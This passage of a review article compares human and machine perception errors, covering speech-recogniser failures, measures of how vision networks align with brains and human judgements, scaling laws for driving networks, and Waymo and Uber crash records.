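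Some of the text that speech recognisers invent comes from their training data. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic* (2025), a study of recognisers for older adults, presents ten of its worst transcripts of Dutch speech. Five had no clear connection with the speaker's words, and two of these probably echoed the video transcripts that Whisper was trained on. During development, Whisper also tended to insert guesses at speakers' names, because many of its training transcripts included them. More transcripts of the same sort would have strengthened this tendency. The developers removed it by briefly training Whisper on transcripts without names.

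Cutting out silence before transcription can prevent a recogniser from inventing text there, but it can also remove quiet speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared 428 studio clips of normal speech with 428 whispered ones. In one set-up, a speech detector discarded audio before it reached Whisper. The error rate was 1.0% on normal speech and 42.9% on whispers, almost all of it from missing words. For several other current systems, including Google's Gemini, the error rates on the two kinds of speech differed by less than one percentage point. The large error came from the detector, so giving Whisper more training data would not have fixed it.

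### Listening in noise

In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) played sentences in noise to native British listeners and two families of recogniser. Whisper large-v3 did better than people in every condition except pub noise, where they were equal. According to the University of Zurich, people tended to write fragments of a sentence, whereas Whisper usually wrote a complete, grammatical sentence but was more likely to fill the gaps with wrong information. An older system, wav2vec 2.0, often produced gibberish in the hardest conditions.

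*Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) found a similar contrast with 40 Arabic sentences in the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. Twenty sighted listeners with normal hearing left out 19% of words, got 12% wrong and added 6%. Whisper left out only 7%, but got 18% wrong and added 19%. The study is small, and its rates for separate types of error don't add up to its overall error rates, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. A single "human level" can also hide a lot of variation between people. In the loudest noise, ten blind listeners reached 85% accuracy, compared with 60% for the sighted group and 55% for Whisper.

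Recognisers trained on more varied speech resemble people more closely in which recordings they transcribe poorly. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to transcribe clean recordings, noisy ones, and noisy ones that software had cleaned up. On the noisy recordings, people had an error rate of 14.4%, compared with 5.9% for Whisper Large v3 Turbo, which was trained on more varied speech, and 29.8% for wav2vec 2.0. Human accuracy on individual recordings correlated more strongly with Whisper's accuracy (0.85) than with wav2vec 2.0's (0.73). The clean-up software also made speech harder to recognise for people and Whisper, but easier for wav2vec 2.0.

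This supports the view that larger, better-trained models become more human-like, with an important exception. Whisper sometimes got stuck in a loop, so de Oliveira and colleagues counted any error rate above 100% as 100%. In their larger set of recordings, one looping transcript had an error rate of more than 2,100%. For a small English version of Whisper, removing the cap lowered the correlation with people from 0.82 to 0.32. The cap was sensible because a few extreme values would otherwise dominate the averages, but it also hides how severe the least human-like errors can be.

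Human transcribers also make characteristic errors. In Gref, Matthiesen and colleagues' *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022), transcribers often wrote what they had understood instead of what the speaker had said. They silently corrected slips of the tongue, which recognisers tend to reproduce. The team estimated human error at 8.7% on clean interviews, compared with 15.6% for their recogniser. The human figure is probably too low, because it measures disagreement between three people who corrected the same machine transcript and could all have overlooked the same mistake.

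Paying attention to meaning also protects people from some absurd mistakes. *Pisets* (2026) describes a recogniser that took a public Russian dictation test. It made fewer spelling and punctuation errors than most human participants, and the examiners gave it a B. But it misrecognised eight words, usually as something far from the intended meaning, such as "skulls" for "ink".

### Speech that is rare in the training data

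The amount of training data for a language is a good predictor of how well Whisper transcribes it. Radford and colleagues estimate that the error rate halves for every 16-fold increase in training hours. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean had more errors than this relation predicts. They use different scripts and are only distantly related to most of the training languages, so training on other languages may help less with these four.

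Error rates also vary across dialects of English. A large version of Whisper had an error rate of 16.2% on interviews with speakers of African American English, compared with 2.7% on clear audiobook recordings. Dialect doesn't explain the whole gap, because informal speech is harder in general. The same model had an error rate of 13.8% on Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained on audiobooks did as well as Whisper on the audiobook recordings, but had an error rate of 35.6% on the interviews. Broader training data therefore greatly reduced errors on the interviews, but didn't eliminate the gap between them and audiobooks.

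Disordered speech is rarer still, and people also find it hard to understand. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation* reports a pilot test with patients who had dysarthria, which makes speech slurred or weak. Whisper did better than most untrained listeners on one patient, but worse than all of them on another patient's sentences. The listeners were not native English speakers, which may have worsened their results.

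*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) shows how much a listener's experience can matter. Eight Czech speakers who didn't know the patient averaged an error rate of 118%, counted by letters instead of words, while four of the patient's assistants averaged 71%. The best assistant, at 42%, did significantly better than a recogniser adapted to the patient's voice. That assistant already knew much of what the patient was likely to say and was used to listening without seeing their face.

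## Measurements of internal representations, and whether they explain the errors

Error counts show where people and machines differ, but not whether they encode the input differently. Researchers therefore also use three main methods to measure representations directly.

### Predicting the activity of neurons

People and monkeys recognise objects using a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream. It starts with V1, whose neurons respond to simple patterns such as edges. It continues through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where some neurons respond to whole objects or faces.

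The first method uses electrodes to record how strongly neurons in a monkey's brain respond to each picture in a set. Researchers give the same pictures to a network and, for each recording site, look for a weighted sum of the network's internal values that reproduces the responses. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used 2,560 pictures and 168 electrodes in IT. They fitted the weights on 90% of the pictures, predicted the responses to the other 10%, and correlated the predictions with the recordings. They divided the result by the highest score possible given the noise in the recordings to get the network's neural alignment. The public benchmark Brain-Score ranks networks this way.

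A high score shows that the network's activity contains much of the information the neurons carry, but not that the network uses this information to choose its answer, because the weighted sum can ignore most of the network's internal values.

### Comparing similarity judgements

The second method compares odd-one-out choices among three pictures. Researchers work out the network's choice from how similar its lists of numbers are for each pair of pictures. If the similarity is 0.7 for a cat and a dog, 0.2 for the cat and a car, and 0.1 for the dog and the car, the network's choice is the car.

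Guessing would match the human choice a third of the time. Because people disagree with each other, the estimated ceiling for matching their choices on THINGS, a collection of 1,854 objects, is about 67%.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that larger networks trained on ImageNet were more accurate but did not consistently match human similarity judgements better. The training objective affected this match more than the network's design or size did.

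### Inputs that a network treats as identical

The third method, which needs no brain recordings, comes from *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with a natural photograph and a picture of random noise. They adjusted the noise until one layer of a network responded to it almost exactly as it did to the photograph. Later layers receive only that layer's output, so they also respond alike, and the network gives the same answer for both pictures. They call the adjusted picture a model metamer.

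Metamers are roughly the reverse of adversarial examples, because the network represents them the same way even though they may look different to people. They test what the network ignores. If it ignores only things that people also ignore when naming an object, such as lighting, people should still recognise the object in the metamer.

People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They easily recognised those made from early layers, but did little better than guessing on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard image networks, five of them trained on larger datasets. It also happened with two speech networks, for which people had to identify a spoken word from 793 options. When the experiments began, three of the image networks were among the top four in a Brain-Score ranking, so a network can predict neural responses relatively well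 and still produce metamers that people can't reliably recognise.

The metamers were still hard for people to recognise when networks were trained without labels or on repainted ImageNet pictures, which make networks rely less on texture. Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, but those from late layers were still harder than natural images.

Other networks also failed to recognise many of these metamers, and the ones that people found hard were generally hard for other networks too. Much of what metamers reveal is therefore peculiar to one network, and can't explain the errors that different networks often share on ordinary and distorted photographs. Metamers are strong evidence that the networks' representations differ from ours, but probably not evidence of the difference that causes those shared errors.

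People might have similar peculiarities, but nobody can make metamers for an individual human brain to check. Feather and colleagues think recognition systems don't need these peculiarities, because several changes to the networks reduced them. They also point out that passing the test would prove little, since a system that copied its input without recognising anything would pass.

### Are the most accurate networks becoming less like brains?

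Around 2013, researchers found that networks trained to recognise objects responded to images in ways similar to IT neurons. More accurate networks also predicted the neurons' responses better. This suggested that engineers would produce better models of the brain just by reducing errors. A group at Brown University reports that the relationship between accuracy and prediction has since reversed.

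Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, first studied which parts of a picture matter for recognition. Their main human data came from ClickMe, a game in which a player reveals the parts of a picture that seem most useful while a network tries to name the object. Averaging many players' choices gives a map of the important pixels. The team made a similar map for a network by calculating how much a small change to each pixel would change the network's decision. They correlated the two maps and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players.

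Of 84 networks, DenseNet121 agreed most with people, at 38% of the level at which people agreed with each other. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8% on ImageNet, reached only 22%, no better than BagNet33, whose accuracy was 63%. People tended to choose parts of objects, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, whereas networks relied more on the surroundings.

Part of the human pattern is a preference for the centre of the picture. A single average map, used for every picture, matched the human maps at least as well as half of the networks did.

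*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 135 networks with recordings from the inferotemporal (IT) cortex of two monkeys. It reported that more accurate networks were worse at predicting the neurons' responses. In the most accurate networks, the units that best fitted the neurons often responded strongly to backgrounds, while the neurons responded to faces, other objects and surroundings associated with faces. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, although at many positions, and the electrodes were in areas that respond strongly to faces. However, the team found the same trend in three larger sets of IT recordings from Brain-Score.

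Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the comparison to hundreds of newer networks. On Brain-Score, alignment with IT rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where networks explained roughly half of the variation in neural responses, and fell at higher accuracies. EVA-02 predicted IT responses no better than a small network from 2019, even though it was one of four networks that beat people on a corrected version of ImageNet in another of the paper's comparisons.

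#### A controlled experiment on scale

The Brown group compared networks that other teams had published, which differed in design, data and training all at once. Gokce and Schrimpf instead trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying the network's size and the number of training images separately. They fitted these curves, in which C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10^13 operations:

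neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55·C^(−0.16)

behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4·C^(−0.06)

The first curve levels off at a neural alignment of 0.48, well below the maximum of 1. The second has no such limit, and the paper predicts that behaviour will approach perfect alignment, but halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation. Reaching 0.9 would take around 10^32 operations, though this estimate could be off by a couple of orders of magnitude because the published exponent is rounded. That is even further beyond current training runs than the 10^30 operations estimated for adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

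Extra training images improved alignment more than extra parameters did. Design also mattered less than data, since networks with very different designs reached similar alignment once they had enough images. Networks trained without labels showed the same overall pattern.

The behavioural score compares a network's mistakes with those of primates on 240 images, so it bears directly on whether errors become more human-like. But it closely followed the networks' accuracy, so part of the improvement probably comes from the networks making fewer errors, as with kappa.

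### Why the studies disagree

Some of the reported decline comes from how the Brown group summarised its results. The 2022 and 2023 papers highlight a frontier of networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and alignment. Such a frontier always slopes downwards, because it excludes any network that is both less accurate and less aligned than another. Comparisons between particular networks, such as ConvNeXt and DenseNet121, are better evidence, and they show that high accuracy does not guarantee high alignment.

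The choice of brain area does not explain the conflict. Both groups used IT recordings from Brain-Score, and Gokce and Schrimpf found that scale helped more in IT than in the earlier visual areas. If the choice of area were responsible, their results for IT should have been worse than their average.

The choice of networks is a more likely explanation. Most of the networks that Gokce and Schrimpf trained learned from at most about 1.5 million images under standard procedures, whereas the published networks included some trained on enormous web collections. Scale alone could produce a plateau, and something else about the newest networks could produce a decline, though we don't know what. Linsley and colleagues found no link, among the more accurate networks, between neural alignment and size, number of layers, training data or type of design. Both groups agree that making current networks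 larger no longer brings them much closer to IT.

A network that looks human-like on one measure may look quite unlike people on another. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 69 measures of similarity to people or monkeys, using scores from 80 networks, and found an average correlation between measures of only 0.198.

They compared the networks' ClickMe and odd-one-out scores with other measures, using the 42 networks that had all the scores. Similarity to the ClickMe maps was not significantly correlated with any other measure. Because the team corrected for multiple comparisons, a correlation had to be about 0.5 to count as significant, so weaker links may exist. Odd-one-out scores were more closely related to alignment with V1 than with IT, or to other measures of behaviour. This is surprising, since choosing the odd one out usually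 depends on what the objects are.

Averaging the measures can hide these disagreements. The two networks with the highest overall Brain-Score ranked only 71st and 75th on neural alignment, because behavioural scores vary more and so dominate the average. The decline in the Brown group's maps is therefore compatible with the finding by Geirhos and colleagues that errors on sketches and silhouettes became more human-like, but neither result measures human-likeness in general.

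### Do large models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the representations of AI models are converging. They report that as image models and language models grow, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even though the former are trained on images and the latter on text. They suggest this happens because images and text are both partial records of the same reality, so models that learn either one well enough will end up with the same statistical description of it.

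If brains approximate the same description, models should also become more like brains as they improve. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out this prediction and notes that Huh and colleagues discuss brains only briefly. Gokce and Schrimpf found that this similarity levelled off, which counts against the prediction for vision, though only for the relatively modest networks and datasets they used.

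Even the evidence that models converge may depend on how similarity is measured. One way to compare two models is to list the items that each represents as closest to a given item, and count how many appear on both lists. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the reported link between better performance and greater similarity appears only with this nearest-neighbour measure. Such a measure could detect that two models represent the same dogs as similar, but miss differences in how they represent dogs relative to fish.

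Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, challenge the evidence for convergence on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), their challenge is that some of the apparent convergence may come from chance correlations, which become more common as the space of possible correlations grows. If so, agreement between larger models would overstate how much they have in common.

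### Prediction and mechanism

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022). As summarised in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, they argue that researchers have not adequately tested whether networks can account for the findings of cognitive science. To show that a network processes images as people do, experimenters should change one feature at a time and compare the effects.

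Otherwise a mismatch between a network and a neuron can go unnoticed, just as a shortcut feature can. On ordinary photographs, for example, a network that responds to fur could predict the activity of a neuron that responds to the outline of a cat.

One reply is that networks have passed some tests of this kind. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports that people and convolutional networks responded in the same way when experimenters changed the energy of the stimulus, roughly the strength of the visual pattern. But the paper suggests that the similarity may come from the stimulus itself rather than from a mechanism that people and networks share.

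Another reply is that it is often unclear which tests a network needs to pass. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, had already argued that researchers often do not know which human functions a model should reproduce, and so cannot say what would prove it wrong. A network that is immune to a visual illusion models human vision poorly in that respect, but it may measure length more accurately.

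The objection by Bowers and colleagues is stronger against claims that networks work like brains than against the claim that representations explain errors, but it applies to both. If a good prediction score can't show that a network and a brain use the same features, a change in that score can't show why their errors differ.

### Changing the representation to see what happens to the errors

A network's representation and its errors might both differ from ours without one causing the other. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that make the representation more human-like. If the second claim is right, the errors should then become more human-like too, though not necessarily fewer.

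#### Training on what people find important

Fel and colleagues added the ClickMe maps to ordinary training on ImageNet, using a method they call the neural harmonizer. In simplified form, the training procedure minimises:

classification loss + λ × (difference between the network's map and the human map)

The number λ sets the weight given to the human maps. For a Vision Transformer, similarity to these maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and ImageNet accuracy improved by about 4%. Results were similar for two convolutional networks, but a third gained little accuracy.

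They also tested whether the networks used the important parts in the same way as people. They showed 199 people pictures with 1% to 100% of the important pixels visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to see each one and decide whether it contained an animal. As more pixels became visible, the harmonised transformer's accuracy rose at a rate closer to people's, although it had not been trained to do this. In the later experiment by Linsley and colleagues, six harmonised networks predicted the responses of IT neurons better than any of the other networks.

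This is the best evidence so far that a more human-like representation changes behaviour in a human-like way. But the experiment doesn't show that the individual errors became more human-like. The accuracy curves average over all the pictures, so a network could match the human curve while failing on different pictures than people do.

#### Training on human similarity judgements

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used odd-one-out choices instead. There were too few human choices to retrain large networks directly, so they worked in steps:

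1. They took SigLIP, a large image-text model, and adjusted its representation to match human choices on THINGS. Its agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%.
2. They used the adjusted model to judge 10 million sets of three ImageNet pictures.
3. They trained other networks to reproduce those judgements, with a penalty for moving too far from their original parameters.

They then collected new choices from 473 people at three levels of difficulty. The table gives the range across the networks they tested. The human figure is how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

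| Pictures shown | Networks before | Networks after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three from different broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three from the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

An ordinary ImageNet classifier scored close to chance on the first kind of question but very well on the third. Its training rewarded separating the classes but not arranging them sensibly. It placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the extra training, lizards moved closer to other animals. Networks can exceed the human figure because they have no random lapses.

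Retraining also made the networks' uncertainty more like people's. On the broad questions, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and how long people took to answer rose from almost zero to about 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model with much more varied training, did about as well as the better ordinary networks but clearly worse than the retrained ones.

Muttenthaler and colleagues present these results as a partial reply to critics, including Bowers and colleagues, who doubt that such networks can organise knowledge into a hierarchy. Ordinary training did not produce the human arrangement, but the same networks could learn it.

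Accuracy also improved. With only one labelled example of each class, the networks did better in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, whose photographs people find easier than networks do, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Removing errors on photographs that people find easy makes the overall pattern somewhat more human-like, but any other method that raised accuracy on them would do the same. These scores don't show whether the networks' remaining mistakes fell on the photographs that people get wrong.

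The improvement in accuracy may not come entirely from the human judgements either, because the networks were also learning from SigLIP, which had been trained on far more images than some of them had. As a control, the team compared a retrained network with one that lacked the human alignment. When the two disagreed about which picture was the odd one out, every participant agreed more often with the retrained network. The human data therefore probably improved the networks' similarity judgements, but this comparison does not show how much the human data contributed to the gains in accuracy.

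#### Adding context

People judge similarity differently in different contexts, whereas most networks represent a picture the same way every time. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, a network picked the dog as the odd one out, because the other two pictures show vehicles. When people saw the same pictures with a deer for context, they picked the canoe.

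The researchers kept the networks' internal features fixed and trained an extra step that uses the context picture to select which features count. This improved the prediction of human choices by up to 15% over a version without context. The gain appeared in all six networks, including three that Muttenthaler's team had already aligned with people. So some of the mismatch comes from how a system compares its representations, as well as from the representations themselves. The main experiment tested similarity choices rather than object recognition, so it doesn't show whether context would make recognition errors more human-like.

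#### When representations and errors change separately

Adversarial training changes both the representation and the errors. Feather and colleagues found that it made metamers more recognisable, and Geirhos and colleagues found that it made errors on distorted images more consistent with human ones. This fits the second claim, but adversarial training might cause each change separately. Among adversarially trained networks, the ones that resisted attacks best did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

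With other interventions, errors can become fewer or more human-like while at least the part of the representation that metamers test stays unlike ours. Training on repainted pictures made a network's errors on texture-shape conflict images more like people's, but did not make its metamers more recognisable. Networks that coped better with distorted images didn't have more recognisable metamers either, even though some had learned from very large datasets.

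Reducing errors can also conflict with making them human-like. *Distinguishing mirror from glass* describes pictures of shiny objects that people consistently misjudge but many networks classify correctly. The network that best modelled human judgements was poor at telling mirror from glass. A perfect copy of the human representation would presumably reproduce people's mistakes.

The interventions therefore support a weaker version of the second claim. Changing what a network treats as important or similar can reduce its errors and make some of its behaviour more human-like. But there is little evidence that it makes the network fail on the same pictures as people, and that evidence comes mainly from adversarial training and repainted pictures, which change other things besides the representation.

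### Other explanations for the difference

Differences in training data and tasks may be why networks and people form different internal representations, so training and representation need not be rival explanations of the errors, as they are often taken to be. Networks usually learn from separate, labelled photographs, whereas people see objects move and turn over several seconds, mostly without labels. *Invariant visual object and face learning in the ventral cortical visual pathway* suggests that this difference in training may be a key reason why networks do not behave as people do.

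Simple changes to the training have not closed the gap. Removing the labels left metamers unrecognisable, as we have seen. Another approach is to train on EcoSet, a collection of over 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories chosen to reflect the objects that matter to people. Gokce and Schrimpf predicted a slightly higher limit on alignment for networks trained on EcoSet than on ImageNet (0.48 compared with 0.46), but Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained on EcoSet matched human similarity judgements very poorly. Both collections consist of still photographs, so neither result tests the effect of watching objects move.

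The training task may matter as much as the training images. A network trained only to name objects can ignore anything that does not affect the name, whereas people also use vision to reach for things, avoid obstacles and read faces. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the most accurate networks may have gained some of their accuracy from shortcuts in ImageNet that predict its labels, which would also make their maps less like people's. If so, the decline in alignment would be due more to a flawed test than to better recognition in general.

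Viewing conditions are a more serious alternative explanation, because they can change a person's errors even when what the person has learned stays the same. Someone who studies a photograph moves their eyes several times a second and sees each spot they look at in sharp detail, whereas most networks use the same resolution throughout. The experiments described here allowed only a brief look, as did the behavioural tests with distorted images. People in the animal test had 550 milliseconds to look and respond, and the monkeys in the 2023 study kept their eyes still while each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds. That leaves little time for feedback between brain areas.

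A network could therefore match a person's first look perfectly and still make mistakes that the person would correct with a second look. To test this, researchers would need to show people and networks the same pictures, vary how long people could look and whether they could move their eyes, and check which shared errors people stopped making when they had more time.

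## Records of deployed systems in driving and breast screening

Most laboratory volunteers saw each picture for a fraction of a second, whereas a driver watches a scene change over several seconds and a radiologist can re-examine an X-ray. Records from roads and clinics are therefore fairer to people, and they include mistakes that injure someone or delay a diagnosis. But they rarely separate perception errors from other faults. A self-driving car also has to forecast where other road users will go (prediction) and choose its own path and speed (planning), and a fault in any of these can cause a crash.

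### More hours of driving

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, measured how forecasting improves with scale at Waymo, a robotaxi company. They used 447,000 hours of driving recorded with human safety drivers in control. Each network used five seconds of history to forecast the next eleven seconds of movement for eight road users.

The networks received the position, heading, speed and size of each road user, along with the road layout and traffic lights, instead of camera images. Other software had already worked out all of this information, so the study provides little evidence about perception itself.

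The team trained 84 networks of 900,000 to 118 million parameters, using seven levels of computation. They measured each network's loss, which is high when the network gave a low probability to what road users actually did. At each level of computation, they estimated the best balance between network size and amount of data. The best loss fell roughly as a power law as computation grew, but the results fitted significantly better to a power law with a floor, a level below which the loss would not fall.

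Forecasting error should have some floor, because a pedestrian waiting at the kerb may step out or stay put, and the previous five seconds often don't determine which. This uncertainty limits forecasting much as the Bayes error limits classification. Baniodeh and colleagues also suggest other causes, including the limited dataset, repeated training passes through it, and details that the perception software leaves out, but they could not separate these causes.

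To test whether a lower loss meant better driving, the team adapted the networks to drive in a simulator. A 30-second test counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Like the loss, failures fell as computation increased. However, some failures were only differences from one person's driving, such as waiting longer at a junction.

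For every tenfold increase in computation, the best results came from networks with about 4.3 times as many parameters, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best forecasting networks were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation. The team suspects that a driving network needs more examples than a language model because unusual situations are rare in the data, which fits the long-tail account of slow learning.

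#### From camera images to a path

In an end-to-end system, a single network turns camera images directly into a driving path. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained such networks at the chip company NVIDIA on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They measured the distance between where the network expected the car to be in three seconds and where the human driver had actually taken it. With this error set to 1 at 16 hours, their fitted curve for the smaller of two networks was:

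error = 1.358·h^(−0.396) + 0.543

h is the number of hours. The formula gives an error of 0.581 at 8,192 hours, and predicts that unlimited data would reduce it by only about another 7%. The team estimated that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000, and 5% about 273,000.

As in the speech experiments at Baidu, much of the limit came from the size of the network. A network with 31.5 million parameters needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the performance of one with 18.4 million parameters trained on 8,192 hours. The fitted curves also somewhat underestimated how much data was needed. A curve based on up to 2,048 hours predicted that one level of accuracy would take 4,793 hours, but it took 8,192.

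In a simulator, driving stopped improving much sooner. On two highway routes with little traffic, the average distance before the car left the drivable area levelled off at about 1 km once the training set reached 256 hours. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to a distribution shift caused by the car's own errors. The training data came from people who kept to their lane, so when the car drifts slightly, the network receives a view of the road that is rare in the recordings. It then makes a larger mistake, and the car drifts further. More recordings of people keeping to their lane would add few examples of recovering from a drift.

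Waymo's driving in simulation kept improving with scale, but its networks received lists of objects instead of artificial camera images, and the two teams counted failures differently. We can't tell which difference matters more.

#### Looking inside the driving networks

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether better driving scores reflect better forecasts. They trained networks to imitate human drivers, using up to about 80,000 nine-second scenes, or 200 hours. These networks also received object positions, not images. Their simulated driving improved with more data but began to level off after about 20,000 scenes.

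The team then trained simple classifiers to use a network's internal activity to predict where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. Networks trained on more data were better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle still appeared too late in their internal activity.

When the researchers altered the network's internal activity to correct a wrong forecast, the path that the same network planned for the car became safer. This is better evidence than a correlation that a representation causes an error, although it concerns forecasts of movement, not recognition.

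### Crashes per mile

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The reduction was much larger for some kinds of injury crash than for others:

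| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Car and pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Car and cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so the 88 rear-end crashes probably include many in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

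Waymo's method follows its peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Its researchers estimate human crash rates from police reports and mileage in the areas where Waymo operates, giving more weight to the districts where it drives most. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because about a third of these go unreported. They do not adjust for time of day, and they leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

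The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, independently compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even minor incidents as crashes, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

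IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%, so Waymo's choice of method is unlikely to explain most of the result. Both comparisons still rely on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. If companies with good records are more willing to publish, the available figures will make driverless cars in general look safer than they are.

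The human comparison group also includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. A car could beat this average because it doesn't get distracted or tired, even if it recognised objects less well than an alert driver. Crash counts also leave out harmless perception errors, such as mistaking a van for a lorry. Waymo's cars can ask a remote human assistant for information in unusual situations, so the record doesn't measure the machine alone. The record is good evidence that the whole service causes less harm than ordinary driving where it operates, but weak evidence about how often the cars' perception is wrong.

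### How many miles would be enough?

Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves reasonably plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

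If each mile is a trial, showing that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death. The requirement rises to about 470 million miles after one death and about 630 million after two. Even a car with a true rate of one death per 200 million miles, half that limit, would have only a 22% chance of completing 300 million miles without a death.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be slightly too few to show a lower death rate than human drivers have, even if nobody had died. The company says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. Serious injuries are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 0.21 crashes that kill or seriously injure someone per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower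 rate.

The calculation assumes that the system stays the same, but companies keep changing their software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), concerns a fault in software that Waymo released on 20 August 2025 and replaced on 5 November. If the fleet drove 4 million miles a week, it would have covered about 44 million miles in those 11 weeks. Even no deaths over that distance would show only that the death rate was below about seven per 100 million miles.

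Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, so the average is reliable for the past but less certain for the current version. The average also applies only to the sort of driving that produced it. None of Waymo's cities in the comparison gets much snow, so the 271.3 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

Images are even less independent as trials than miles driven. If a car correctly identifies a parked van in 300 successive video frames, it has passed closer to one test than 300.

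### The pedestrian in Tempe

Individual failures can show what a crash rate hides. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system recorded in the last few seconds:

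| Seconds before impact | Category assigned to the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
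| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Perception failed first. The sensors picked the woman up 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

The prediction software made this much worse. Each time the category changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it could not detect that the woman had been moving steadily towards the car's lane. When the object stayed classified as a vehicle or bicycle long enough for the system to predict some movement, it predicted that the object would travel along its lane, not across it.

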